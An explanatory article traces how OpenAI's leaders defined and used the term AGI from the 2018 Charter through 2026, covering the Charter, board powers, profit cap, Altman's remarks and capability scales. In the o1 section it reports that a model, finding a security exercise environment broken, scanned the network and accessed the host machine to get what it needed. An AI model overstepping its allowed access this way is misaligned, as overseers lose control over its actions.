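# How OpenAI's leaders have used the term AGI, from the 2018 Charter to December 2026

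## What OpenAI meant by AGI and what depended on it, 2018 to 2023

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI broadly means AI with wide abilities at or above the human level, but researchers have never agreed on an exact definition, and OpenAI has published more than one. The definition mattered in practice because OpenAI tied a promise to its rivals, the powers of its board and its contract with its largest investor to the arrival of AGI. From 2024 its leaders played the term down, and in September 2026 they announced an "AGI era" without formally declaring AGI.

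Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security, for systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence, according to an excerpt on the question-and-answer site AI Stack Exchange. Around 2002 the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel as the title for a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, and Goertzel then spread it, as Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*

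### The Charter definition

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the merit of depending on what systems can do in the economy, so nobody has to settle whether a machine thinks or understands. But the Charter leaves open several questions that anyone applying the definition would have to answer.

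"Highly autonomous" refers to how much a system does without a person directing it. A program that answers a question and then waits for the next would not qualify, however good its answers. The Charter gives no measure of autonomy, such as the length of a job that a system must finish alone. In March 2019, OpenAI founders Brockman and Sutskever left the phrase out of *The OpenAI Mission*, which defined AGI as "automated systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That is a lower bar, since payroll software, for example, is automated but not highly autonomous.

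"Outperform" means doing better than humans, not just matching them. The definition does not specify which humans, and a system might beat the typical worker in a trade but lose to an experienced professional or the best practitioner in the world. It also leaves out cost. A system that did slightly worse work than people at a hundredth of the price would upend the labor market but, on a literal reading, would still not be AGI.

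"Most" presumably means more than half, but the share could reasonably be measured in occupations, hours worked or wages paid. These measures can give different answers, because highly paid office jobs make up a larger share of total wages than of total hours.

The Charter's phrase "economically valuable work" does not exclude physical labor such as nursing, building, cooking and driving, which is plainly valuable. If that labor counts, a system confined to a computer would have to outperform humans at nearly everything else to reach "most", or it would need capable robots. The work that counts as valuable also changes over time. When machines take over a task, its price tends to fall, and people move to tasks that machines still do badly. The same system could therefore get different results when tested against the jobs of 2018 and those of a later year.

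The vague wording became a problem because OpenAI also used it to settle questions of money and control. It would have mattered little in a mission statement alone. Brockman and Sutskever conceded that it was hard to know how far away AGI was, so OpenAI had little reason to specify how to measure it.

### The looser wording of 2023

In February 2023, a few months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published a second definition of AGI. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post on the company's website, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's About page used the same phrase in 2024, under the heading *Our vision for the future of AGI*. OpenAI did not present the new definition as a change. The opening sentence of the 2023 post links to the Charter, as if the two definitions were interchangeable.

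The Charter's definition of AGI and "generally smarter than humans" are not equivalent, and neither is simply a stricter version of the other. A system might answer any written question in law, medicine or engineering better than a specialist, but act only when asked and lose track of any project that lasts more than a day. Most people would call it generally smarter than humans, but it would fail the Charter definition because it is not highly autonomous and because much paid work consists of carrying projects to completion. Conversely, a large collection of specialized machines, each better than people at one job, might together cover most paid work although none of them was smart in any general sense. A claim that OpenAI has reached AGI therefore needs a note of which definition the speaker has in mind.

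OpenAI's leaders expected AGI to bring large benefits and serious risks under either wording. Brockman and Sutskever compared it to a "hyper-effective company". Their example of the benefits was a network of computerized doctors that would build up more clinical experience than any human could. The risks they listed included goals that the operator had specified badly and "an out-of-control economy". In the 2023 post, OpenAI wrote that it would "operate as if these risks are existential", although it knew that some people in the field thought them fictitious.

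In these documents, OpenAI still described AGI as one stage in a longer process. It wrote in the Charter that it expected AI to have broad effects on society before AGI. In the 2023 post it called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and associated the gravest dangers with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The rules OpenAI had written for itself, however, would change sharply at AGI.

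### The promise to stop and assist

In the most unusual of these rules, a promise in the Charter, OpenAI would give up competing if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, and would help that project instead. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would turn into a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A year later OpenAI (2019) added that it was willing to merge with such an organization even if OpenAI's investors received reduced payouts or none.

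Since the trigger is a forecast, OpenAI would have to act on its own estimate, before anyone had built AGI. It would also have to judge that the rival shared its values and took safety seriously, which is a lot to concede about a competitor. The words "before we do" are also a problem if two laboratories each have a good chance of reaching AGI within two years and neither is clearly ahead. The promise was meant to prevent such a race, yet OpenAI could reasonably say that no other project had come close before it did. A defender might reply that no company would accept a mechanical trigger years in advance, and that a public commitment has some force through reputation alone. That seems fair, but it makes the promise more a statement of intent than a rule.

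OpenAI has not amended or formally replaced the Charter. The software developer Simon Willison traced its wording through archived pages and found it unchanged since at least March 2019 (Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The full text, including the promise, was still on the company's website in June 2026.

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published five principles in addition to its Charter: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) did not mention the Charter, define AGI or repeat the promise to help a rival that came close to AGI first. The closest he came was to say he expected that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further. In a June 2026 statement of its public policy agenda, OpenAI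 (2026) described its work as guided by the five principles. They seem to have taken over the Charter's role in practice, though OpenAI has not said so.

The Charter's legal standing comes from a corporate restructuring in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, set conditions before they agreed not to object. Delaware required the new company to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the company to publish the Charter. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice of certain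 changes listed in the memorandum, including a new mission or a move out of the state, but the list does not include edits to the Charter.

In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), critics of the restructuring, one of them a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the condition as an important concession. But they noted that the promise would legally bind the new company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. An outsider who wanted OpenAI to honor the promise would probably have to persuade one of the two attorneys general to act.

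### The board's power to decide

OpenAI gave the board of its nonprofit the job of deciding when AGI had arrived. "The board determines when we've attained AGI", the company wrote on an earlier version of its web page about its structure, which CryptoSlate quoted in *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*. The decision would have had an immediate commercial effect, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had rights only to technology that fell short of AGI. Altman told senators in May 2023 that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern" (*Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*).

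The reasoning was that people without a financial interest should make a decision that could cost investors a lot of money. When OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, it allowed only a minority of directors to hold a stake in it at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. These rules addressed the directors' motives but gave them no method for deciding whether a system was AGI. The only published standard was the Charter definition, and because of the gaps described above, two honest boards could have disagreed about the same system.

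By late 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* web page no longer mentioned the power. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the for-profit company's directors and can replace them, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain concluded that the nonprofit has no right to govern AGI beyond these powers, and called this "a poignant loss".

There is also little separation between the people who oversee the mission and those who run the business. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring.

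### The cap on profits

By contrast, a declaration of AGI would not have triggered the profit cap. OpenAI created the cap in March 2019, when it needed billions of dollars for computing power and found that a nonprofit could not raise that much. It set up a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple and everything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors the multiple was 100, so a stake of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds and negotiated them with each investor. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as in the "single digits", according to a forum post titled *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

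An ordinary successful company would never return several hundred times its investors' money, so the cap on investors' returns would matter only if OpenAI built something on the scale of AGI. In the 2023 post, OpenAI justified the cap by saying it would share the benefits with society and remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and so to risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

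The October 2025 restructuring abolished the cap, and all shareholders now own ordinary stock. The Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, in place of its claim on everything above the cap. OpenAI has since added a note to the 2023 post to warn readers that its description of the company's structure is out of date.

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how large the profits turn out to be. Suppose the caps added up to $100 billion and the nonprofit received nothing until investors had been paid that much. If total profits were *P* billion dollars, the nonprofit would get *P* − 100 under the old terms and 0.26*P* under the new ones. The two are equal when *P* is about 135, and below that the new terms are better for the nonprofit. If profits reached $1 trillion, it would get $900 billion under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones.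 The real terms are more complicated, and OpenAI has not published the caps, but it is clear enough that the nonprofit gave up the most if profits are very large, which is the outcome the cap was designed for.

The Foundation has some protection in that case because it holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares are involved. Not For Private Gain also objected that the warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer speed, although the Foundation's committee is supposed to be able to stop a dangerous release.

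## 2024: AGI will come sooner and matter less

Until 2023 OpenAI described AGI as an event with very large consequences, good or bad. In 2024 Altman began telling audiences that it would come fairly soon and that life would go on much as before. He said this at least four times that year, adding something each time.

### Altman's remarks, January to December 2024

In January, at a Bloomberg event during the World Economic Forum in Davos, Altman said AGI might come in the "reasonably close-ish future" but would change both the world and jobs "much less than we all think". Tangermann noted in *Sam Altman Says Human-Tier AI Is Coming Soon* that others at Davos were predicting dramatic job losses in 2024.

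Altman appeared that week with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. He predicted that when AGI came "the world will freak out for two weeks" and people would then return to their ordinary concerns, according to VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI*. He expected AGI to be "surprisingly continuous", with a better model each year and no sudden jump. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, reminded him that a decision by OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights to the technology. Altman answered that AGI would give the board "a moment to reconsider" and that he hoped to keep selling products. In the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024), he describes AI as a better tool that would leave people to choose among ideas and make decisions.

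Around the same time, Altman told Bill Gates that AI would be the fastest technology revolution "by far", and he worried about how quickly society would have to adapt (Slashdot, *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*). He was therefore not playing down AI in general. These remarks are compatible with his prediction that AGI would matter "less than we all think" if people expected something even more extreme, but that phrase doesn't specify how much change people expected.

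On April 24 Altman spoke to students at Stanford University, which published the recording in May. When the host, Ravi Belani, reminded him that he had once defined AGI as software with the competence of a median human, Altman called that "too loose of a definition" (Stanford eCorner, *The Possibilities of AI*, 2024). He said that people who ask for a date really want to know when their lives and the economy will be very different, and that this might not happen when AGI arrives. He said he could imagine AI with "PhD level intelligence in any area", perhaps even doing some research by itself, followed by years in which nobody could detect a change in global economic growth. He conceded that this had not been his original intuition and said he had given up trying to offer a timeline for AGI.

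Belani also asked Altman whether he feared a cataclysm or something more gradual, like the effect of TikTok on people's attention. Altman said he was more concerned about the subtle dangers "because I think we're more likely to overlook those", though he called the cataclysmic ones really serious. The subtle danger he named was that the technology might advance too fast for society to work out a new social contract in time.

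Later that day he told a smaller Stanford audience that GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model when it was released in 2023, had met with "two weeks of freaking out", after which people complained and asked for GPT-5. His Davos forecast seems to generalize from that one episode. The Stanford Daily's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talks AI development and society* (2024) reports that he also said AGI could replace doctors and lawyers and so bring medical and legal help to the poor. That is hard to reconcile with jobs changing "much less", unless he was thinking of a later stage.

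The best-known version of the argument comes from the investment podcast *20VC*, whose host, Harry Stebbings, interviewed Altman at an OpenAI event for developers. Recall's *Sam Altman* (2024), a machine-made summary, dates the episode to November 4, 2024. Altman expected technology to improve at an extraordinary rate over the next five years, but he thought people would say, "man, the AGI moment came and went", and society would change "surprisingly little". He compared this to the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in a written conversation. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*, he said that five years earlier people would have doubted that computers could pass the test, and that little happened when they did. Altman was forecasting how people would look back from about 2029. His remarks that AGI had already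 gone by came later.

On December 4, Andrew Ross Sorkin of The New York Times interviewed Altman at the paper's DealBook Summit in New York. Altman guessed that "we will hit AGI sooner than most people in the world think" and that "it will matter much less", Heath reported in The Verge article *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. Altman expected economic disruption to take longer than people thought because of the "inertia in society", with perhaps little change in the first couple of years and then perhaps a lot. He also said that many of the safety concerns "actually don't come at the AGI moment", because there would be "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". He said OpenAI meant to treat AGI as a marker along the way and had left itself "some flexibility", as quoted in Windows Central's *The safety concerns expressed actually don't come at the AGI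 moment*.

Altman seems never to have made the whole argument in one place, but his remarks fit together. He sees AGI as a lower bar than people imagine, and thinks machines can pass it without changing society much, at least at first, as they did with the Turing test. He expects the main dangers to come later, as AI moves from AGI toward superintelligence.

### Whether the bar is lower than people imagine

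The meaning of Altman's forecast depends on the definition of AGI. The episode notes for The New York Times' *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024) describe it as "a machine that can do anything the human brain can do". A listener using that definition would have heard Altman predict that such a machine would soon exist and hardly matter, which is an astonishing claim. The forecast is much more modest under the median-human definition, because a system could match an ordinary person on many tasks and still need constant direction.

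Altman had some support for the view that people's expectations change. In a talk at the Technical University of Munich, he said that ten years earlier "a lot of people" would have taken systems like GPT-4 for AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* connects this with the "AI effect", the habit of no longer counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it. His remark is a fair observation about people's impressions but weak evidence that the standard for AGI is low, because first impressions of a chatbot are a poor guide to whether it can do a job. GPT-4 could draft a legal memo but could not take over a lawyer's caseload, so it did not meet the Charter definition. Altman himself told the Stanford students that ChatGPT was "mildly embarrassing at best".

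Heath complained that Altman had made AGI sound less grand than before, and that OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. He noted that this was convenient for OpenAI, which could escape parts of its contract with Microsoft by declaring AGI, without waiting for superintelligence. He added that The Verge had heard of a plan to "weave together" OpenAI's language models and declare the result AGI.

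Heath attributed the bigger promise, that AGI would "automate the great majority of intellectual labor", to the Charter, but the phrase is not in it, and OpenAI did not change the Charter definition in 2024. OpenAI has not since made the kind of declaration he described. But he was right about the consequences OpenAI's leaders attached to the word. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that AGI could "elevate humanity" and speed up the whole economy. If those effects now had to wait for a later stage, Altman was using AGI to mean something smaller, although the official definition was the same.

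The contract gave Altman a reason to prefer a low bar for AGI. Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* suggests that he had another reason, because Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, partly over fears about AGI. A company in OpenAI's position also gains if governments and the public stay calm while investors stay excited. None of this shows that Altman was insincere or that his forecast was wrong. He gave the same forecast at Davos and Stanford, in answer to different questions.

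### What the Turing test comparison proves

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, proposed the Turing test in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing set no official pass mark, so people can reasonably disagree about when a machine first passed. Altman was right that no great upheaval followed, and the example shows that a famous milestone can be reached without one.

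The passing of the Turing test drew little attention partly because the test measures whether a machine can imitate a person in conversation, which few employers need. A machine can pass and still be unable to keep a company's accounts or complete a project, so there was no reason to expect the economy to change the day one passed.

The Charter's definition of AGI, unlike the Turing test, is based on the work a system can do. A system that met this definition would be useful to almost every employer from the start, and thousands of copies could run day and night. For society to change "surprisingly little", employers would have to leave most of that ability unused. They might for a while, but the Turing test gives no reason to think they would for long.

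The comparison works better for weaker definitions. Altman's Stanford example of PhD-level AI with no visible effect on growth may describe a system that falls short of the Charter definition. Researchers are a small part of the workforce, so a tool that made them much more productive could leave most paid work untouched for years. Altman later drew a similar distinction. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he associated GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with something like passing the Turing test, and GPT-5 with the first "glimmer of AI doing new science". Making discoveries adds something to the world that imitating conversation does not, so the Turing test's quiet passing is weak evidence about the effects of AI that does new science.

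### How slowly a new technology spreads

The better argument for Altman's forecast is that employers have to reorganize before they can benefit from a new technology, which can take far longer than inventing it. Factories took decades to rebuild around the electric motor. AI faces further obstacles: laws that require a licensed human to sign off, disputes over who pays for mistakes, customers who want to deal with a person, and physical work that software cannot do without robots.

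There is also an economic reason why large gains in some kinds of work may raise growth only slightly. When machines make one product very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and the sectors that have not improved make up more of the economy. Farming once accounted for about half of the output of countries that are now rich, but after enormous gains in productivity it accounts for a few percent.

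How noticeable AGI's economic effects are would depend heavily on how fast people adopt it. Suppose machines can do a share *s* of all work at almost no cost, and each unit of output still requires the same amount of the remaining work. If workers move to the remaining tasks, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. If *s* is 60%, the limit is 2.5 times. An economy that got there in five years would grow by about 20% a year. Over 40 years it would grow by about 2.3% a year, roughly what a rich country might manage anyway. Adoption usually starts slowly, so growth in the first few years could be below either average.

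So Altman could be right about the first years even under the Charter definition. But by the same calculation, slow adoption spreads the change over a longer time without making it smaller. Altman accepted this at Stanford, where he said that technology changes things less than people think in the short term and more in the long term. On *20VC* he compared AI to the transistor, which lifted the whole economy though most people never think about it.

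It is also unclear how well older technologies predict the spread of this one. Belani, introducing Altman at Stanford, mentioned that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch. Those users needed only a web browser, and most were not reorganizing a business, so the figure is better evidence of access than of economic effect. However, much of the delay with past technologies came from people having to redesign jobs, write software and train staff, and a system that met the Charter definition could presumably do much of that work. People who accept Altman's forecast and those who reject it probably disagree mainly about how much would still slow the spread, beyond law, trust and physical construction.

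### Whether the dangers come after AGI

Altman's claim about safety only partly reversed OpenAI's earlier position. In its 2023 post, OpenAI had already tied the worst dangers to superintelligence, but it also warned that AGI itself would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". Beebom quoted that warning alongside the DealBook remark.

Some of these dangers do not require a machine far more capable than people. A system as good as a skilled specialist could help a criminal write malware or commit fraud on a large scale. A system capable enough to meet the Charter definition would threaten many people's jobs. The slow adjustment that worried Altman at Stanford would also begin before superintelligence. When a student at the same talk asked how AGI would affect geopolitics, Altman said it might change the balance of power "maybe more than any other technology".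 That view is hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI will matter much less than people expect.

The claim is more plausible for the danger that people lose control of AI altogether, since a system might need to be much more capable than its overseers to escape them. If that danger lies years beyond AGI, there is less reason to insist, as OpenAI did in the Charter, that safeguards be ready before AGI. On Altman's account, a company could reach AGI before finishing its safety work and still have time to complete it.

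That depends on a long interval between AGI and superintelligence. Altman had recently written that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and 3,000 days is a little over eight years. But AI research is economically valuable work, so a system that met the Charter definition might well be better at it than the people who built it, and a company could set many copies to work on the next model. AGI would then shorten the interval. Any flaw in its goals could also affect the systems it helped to design. The safeguards would therefore have to be in place at about the time AGI arrived, even if the worst dangers came later.

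Altman's defense of gradual release is the best answer to this. He told the Stanford students that building "AGI in a basement" while the world walked along blindfolded would not make OpenAI a good neighbor. Releasing imperfect models early lets a company find its mistakes and gives institutions time to react. This works well for failures that people notice and can reverse, but less well for the subtle dangers, which Altman himself said people are likely to overlook. A gradual path also has no obvious point at which to stop and check, whereas the AGI threshold, though vague, at least gave OpenAI's board an occasion to make a decision.

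Saying that the dangers will come later is reassuring only if someone is preparing for them. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, left the company in 2024. He called building smarter-than-human machines "an inherently dangerous endeavor" and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

At DealBook, Sorkin asked whether Altman trusted governments, or anyone, to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence. Altman said he had faith that researchers would solve the technical problems, and that countries would then have to coordinate, which "seems challenging". Morrow objected in *Sam Altman, AI's biggest star, sure hopes someone figures out*, a CNN commentary, that international coordination works "slowly, inefficiently and often not at all". If Morrow is right, governments would have to start coordinating well before AGI, even if superintelligence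 came long after it.

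## The five-level scale of July 2024

Altman was at the time describing AGI as one marker on a continuous path. At an all-hands meeting on July 9, 2024, OpenAI's leaders presented five levels for tracking progress along that path toward AI that can outperform people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* reported the levels two days later. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company planned to share them with investors and others outside the company.

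Executives and other senior leaders had put the scale together. They considered it a work in progress and planned to collect feedback from employees, investors and the board before possibly changing it.

### The wording of the levels

OpenAI's document gave each level a name and a short phrase, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* listed from Bloomberg's copy. Bloomberg described some of the levels more fully. In September 2024 Altman went through the scale again at an event with T-Mobile, and Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* gave a slightly different version.

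| Level | Name | Phrase in OpenAI's document | Other descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Bloomberg: the kind of AI available in mid-2024 |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Bloomberg: basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Bloomberg: systems that can act for a user over several days |
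| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Bloomberg: AI that can come up with innovations; Maginative: AI capable of new scientific discoveries |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | Bloomberg: the same |

The differences between the columns are large enough to change whether a system meets a level. A program that fills in one web form takes an action, but it does not work for several days. A search engine aids invention but does not make discoveries. At Level 2, the longer description sets a higher standard for the person, who has a doctorate, but makes the task easier by limiting it to "basic" problems. The person also has no tools, which favors the machine.

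OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at Level 1 and "on the cusp" of Level 2. They demonstrated a research project using GPT-4 that they thought showed some new skills close to human reasoning, according to a person who described the meeting to Bloomberg. The spokesperson said only that OpenAI was always testing new capabilities internally.

It is hard to know how much the leaders were claiming. The company thought it had nearly reached Level 2, whose description refers to a person with a doctorate. But The Decoder noted that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was predicting PhD-level AI in about a year and a half. The two statements are consistent if "basic problem-solving" is much less demanding than what Murati had in mind, which would make Level 2 less impressive than its description suggests.

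### What the scale leaves out

The published wording of the five levels includes no tests, so it does not specify which problems a Reasoner must solve, how many it must get right, or how often an Agent may fail. It also does not specify who decides whether a model has reached a level. In practice, OpenAI's leaders assigned the levels to OpenAI's models. Axios doubted that the scale made things clearer, because "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI. It suggested that AI companies might be moving their hand-waving "from one set of words to another".

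AGI is also missing from the scale. The day after Bloomberg's report, Goldman (2024) asked in Fortune (*OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*) whether OpenAI would claim AGI at Level 5, Level 4, or a future Level 6. She also could not find a place for superintelligence. She guessed that OpenAI had a reason to be vague, since the word AGI alarmed people and declaring it would have commercial consequences. This is speculation, but she was right that readers could not tell from the scale how close OpenAI was to AGI.

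The Decoder took the Charter definition to correspond to Level 5. That is a natural reading, but a system could meet either standard without meeting the other. A system that outperforms people at most individual jobs would arguably meet the Charter definition, but it would not reach Level 5 if many copies of it could not coordinate well enough to run a company. A system that could only run a small online shop from end to end would fall far short of the Charter definition, but it would reach Level 5 on the literal wording, because OpenAI's phrase "the work of an organization" covers a three-person shop as well as a hospital or an army.

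The wording of Level 5 also does not distinguish superintelligence from human-level performance. It could describe a system that does an organization's work about as well as its human staff, or one that combines thousands of fast copies into something no human organization could match.

The order of the levels is also questionable. The first two concern what a system can talk about and solve, the third how it operates, the fourth what it produces, and the fifth how large a job it can do. A system may not meet these criteria in order. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, aids scientific discovery, so on the short wording it belongs at Level 4, even though it cannot hold a conversation, which is Level 1.

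OpenAI first used the scale to give employees a shared picture of where the research was heading, and a rough picture may be enough for that. Detailed tests also go out of date quickly. But people outside the company learn little from a claim to have reached a level unless they can find out what would have counted as not reaching it.

### The levels OpenAI's leaders assigned

In September 2024, about two months after the meeting, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model code-named Strawberry that works through a problem before it answers. Altman made the first new level assignment at the T-Mobile event, saying that o1's reasoning was taking the company from Level 1 to the beginning of Level 2, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). He said that move had taken a while, but that Level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly". He also compared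 o1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and told people to expect large improvements.

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 was already blurred in OpenAI's own safety testing of o1, which the company released as a reasoning model. Testers gave o1 a security exercise that involved breaking into software running in a sealed-off environment, but the environment failed to start. The model then took a series of actions that nobody had anticipated. It scanned the network, gained access to the machine hosting the exercise and got the information it needed there.

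On January 23, 2025, Altman and three colleagues launched Operator, which uses a web browser to carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's forum announcement *Live 23rd January '25* (2025) confirms the date. In the rough transcript GoTranscript's *AI Operator Launch* (2025), Altman calls Operator "the beginning of our step into agents, level 3, on our tiers". If Operator counts as Level 3, his forecast that Level 3 would follow quickly came true within about four months. This is weak confirmation, because Altman both made the forecast and assigned Operator to Level 3.

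A stricter standard for Level 3 would have required agents to act reliably. In July 2024, The Decoder reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, expected such agents to arrive only with GPT-6, and it equated them with Level 3. Operator belonged to the GPT-4 generation. The two men may have agreed about the technology and differed only over whether an agent has to be reliable.

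The leaders' phrasing also made their level assignments hard to contradict. They described OpenAI as "on the cusp" of Level 2, then at its beginning, then at the beginning of Level 3. These were probably honest descriptions of gradual progress, but they let OpenAI move up the scale without having to show that it had finished a level.

PYMNTS' *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold* quotes an interview with Altman that Bloomberg published on January 5, 2025, less than three weeks before the Operator launch. Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said of the levels that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". He hoped the levels would give "more specific grounding" on progress than a yes-or-no question about AGI.

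The remark is plausible even for Level 1. Some people in 2014 would have called a fluent chatbot AGI, as Altman had said in Munich. But if every level is AGI to somebody, reaching a level cannot settle an argument about AGI, and OpenAI's board would still have needed some other standard to make a decision.

In the same interview Altman cited OpenAI's result on the ARC-AGI challenge, a test designed to depend on reasoning more than on training data. He said that its organizers had set 85% as a pass and that OpenAI's system had scored 87.5%. Outsiders had set the test and the pass mark, so anyone could see what counted as success. PYMNTS reported in its headline that the model had passed an "AGI threshold", but a high score on one reasoning test does not show that a system can do most paid work, or even that it is "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's levels describe abilities that matter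 a great deal, such as doing the work of an organization, but provide no way to measure them.

### Google DeepMind's separate ratings

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had tried to combine breadth with measurement eight months before OpenAI's meeting. Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, examined nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. A definition should:

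- concern what a system can do, whatever the process inside it;
- count both generality (breadth) and performance (depth);
- cover cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, without requiring physical ones;
- depend on what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it;
- use realistic tasks that people value;
- describe stages along the path as well as an endpoint.

The Charter definition leaves open whether physical tasks count, and excluding them would settle that question. If potential is enough, a company can show that it has built AGI without replacing any workers.

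Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel two decades earlier, co-wrote the paper. He and his colleagues rated a system's performance by comparing it with people's, and separately rated its generality as narrow or general.

| Performance level | Compared with people | Narrow example | General example as of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About the level of an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
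| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Google Assistant | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

In the September 2025 version of *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, its authors renamed Level 4 "Exceptional".

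Because the two ratings are separate, AlphaFold can be rated superhuman at one task without having any generality. The whole general column consists of degrees of AGI, the highest of which is superintelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a preprint on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, matches most earlier ideas of AGI to the second degree, Competent AGI. The Charter definition probably belongs higher. Morris and colleagues expected widespread replacement of human labor at Expert AGI, and a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work would be close to causing that.

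"Levels of AGI" also linked risks to levels, in a way that partly supports what Altman said at the DealBook Summit. It described extreme risks, such as an AI deceiving its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, as most likely to emerge at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels. But it placed economic disruption and job losses at Expert AGI, and misuse by people at the lower levels.

Axios wrote in July 2024 that neither OpenAI's nor DeepMind's levels allowed for AI acting without human direction. This was wrong about DeepMind, where Morris and colleagues had rated autonomy on a third scale. It runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. They kept autonomy separate from capability because people can choose to give a very capable system little freedom.

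Their scheme was far from a usable test. They did not propose a benchmark, and they left open which tasks a general system must master. They hesitated to set a pass mark, saying only that the share of tasks would be "a very high percentage" and probably below 100%. To show that a system has not reached a level, testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Confirming that a system has reached a level is harder because testers can always invent new tasks, which is why they wanted any benchmark to keep growing.

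According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel further object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that a system is rarely just narrow or general. They instead propose five levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. This seems right. A coding assistant that can also write reports and analyze data is broader than AlphaGo and narrower than a person, but a two-way choice requires labeling it either narrow or general.

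In March 2026 Legg and other DeepMind researchers published a more detailed plan for testing, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). It divided intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would set tasks for each faculty that the system had not seen before, and an independent third party would audit the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. The researchers could then report what percentage of people the system beat in each faculty.

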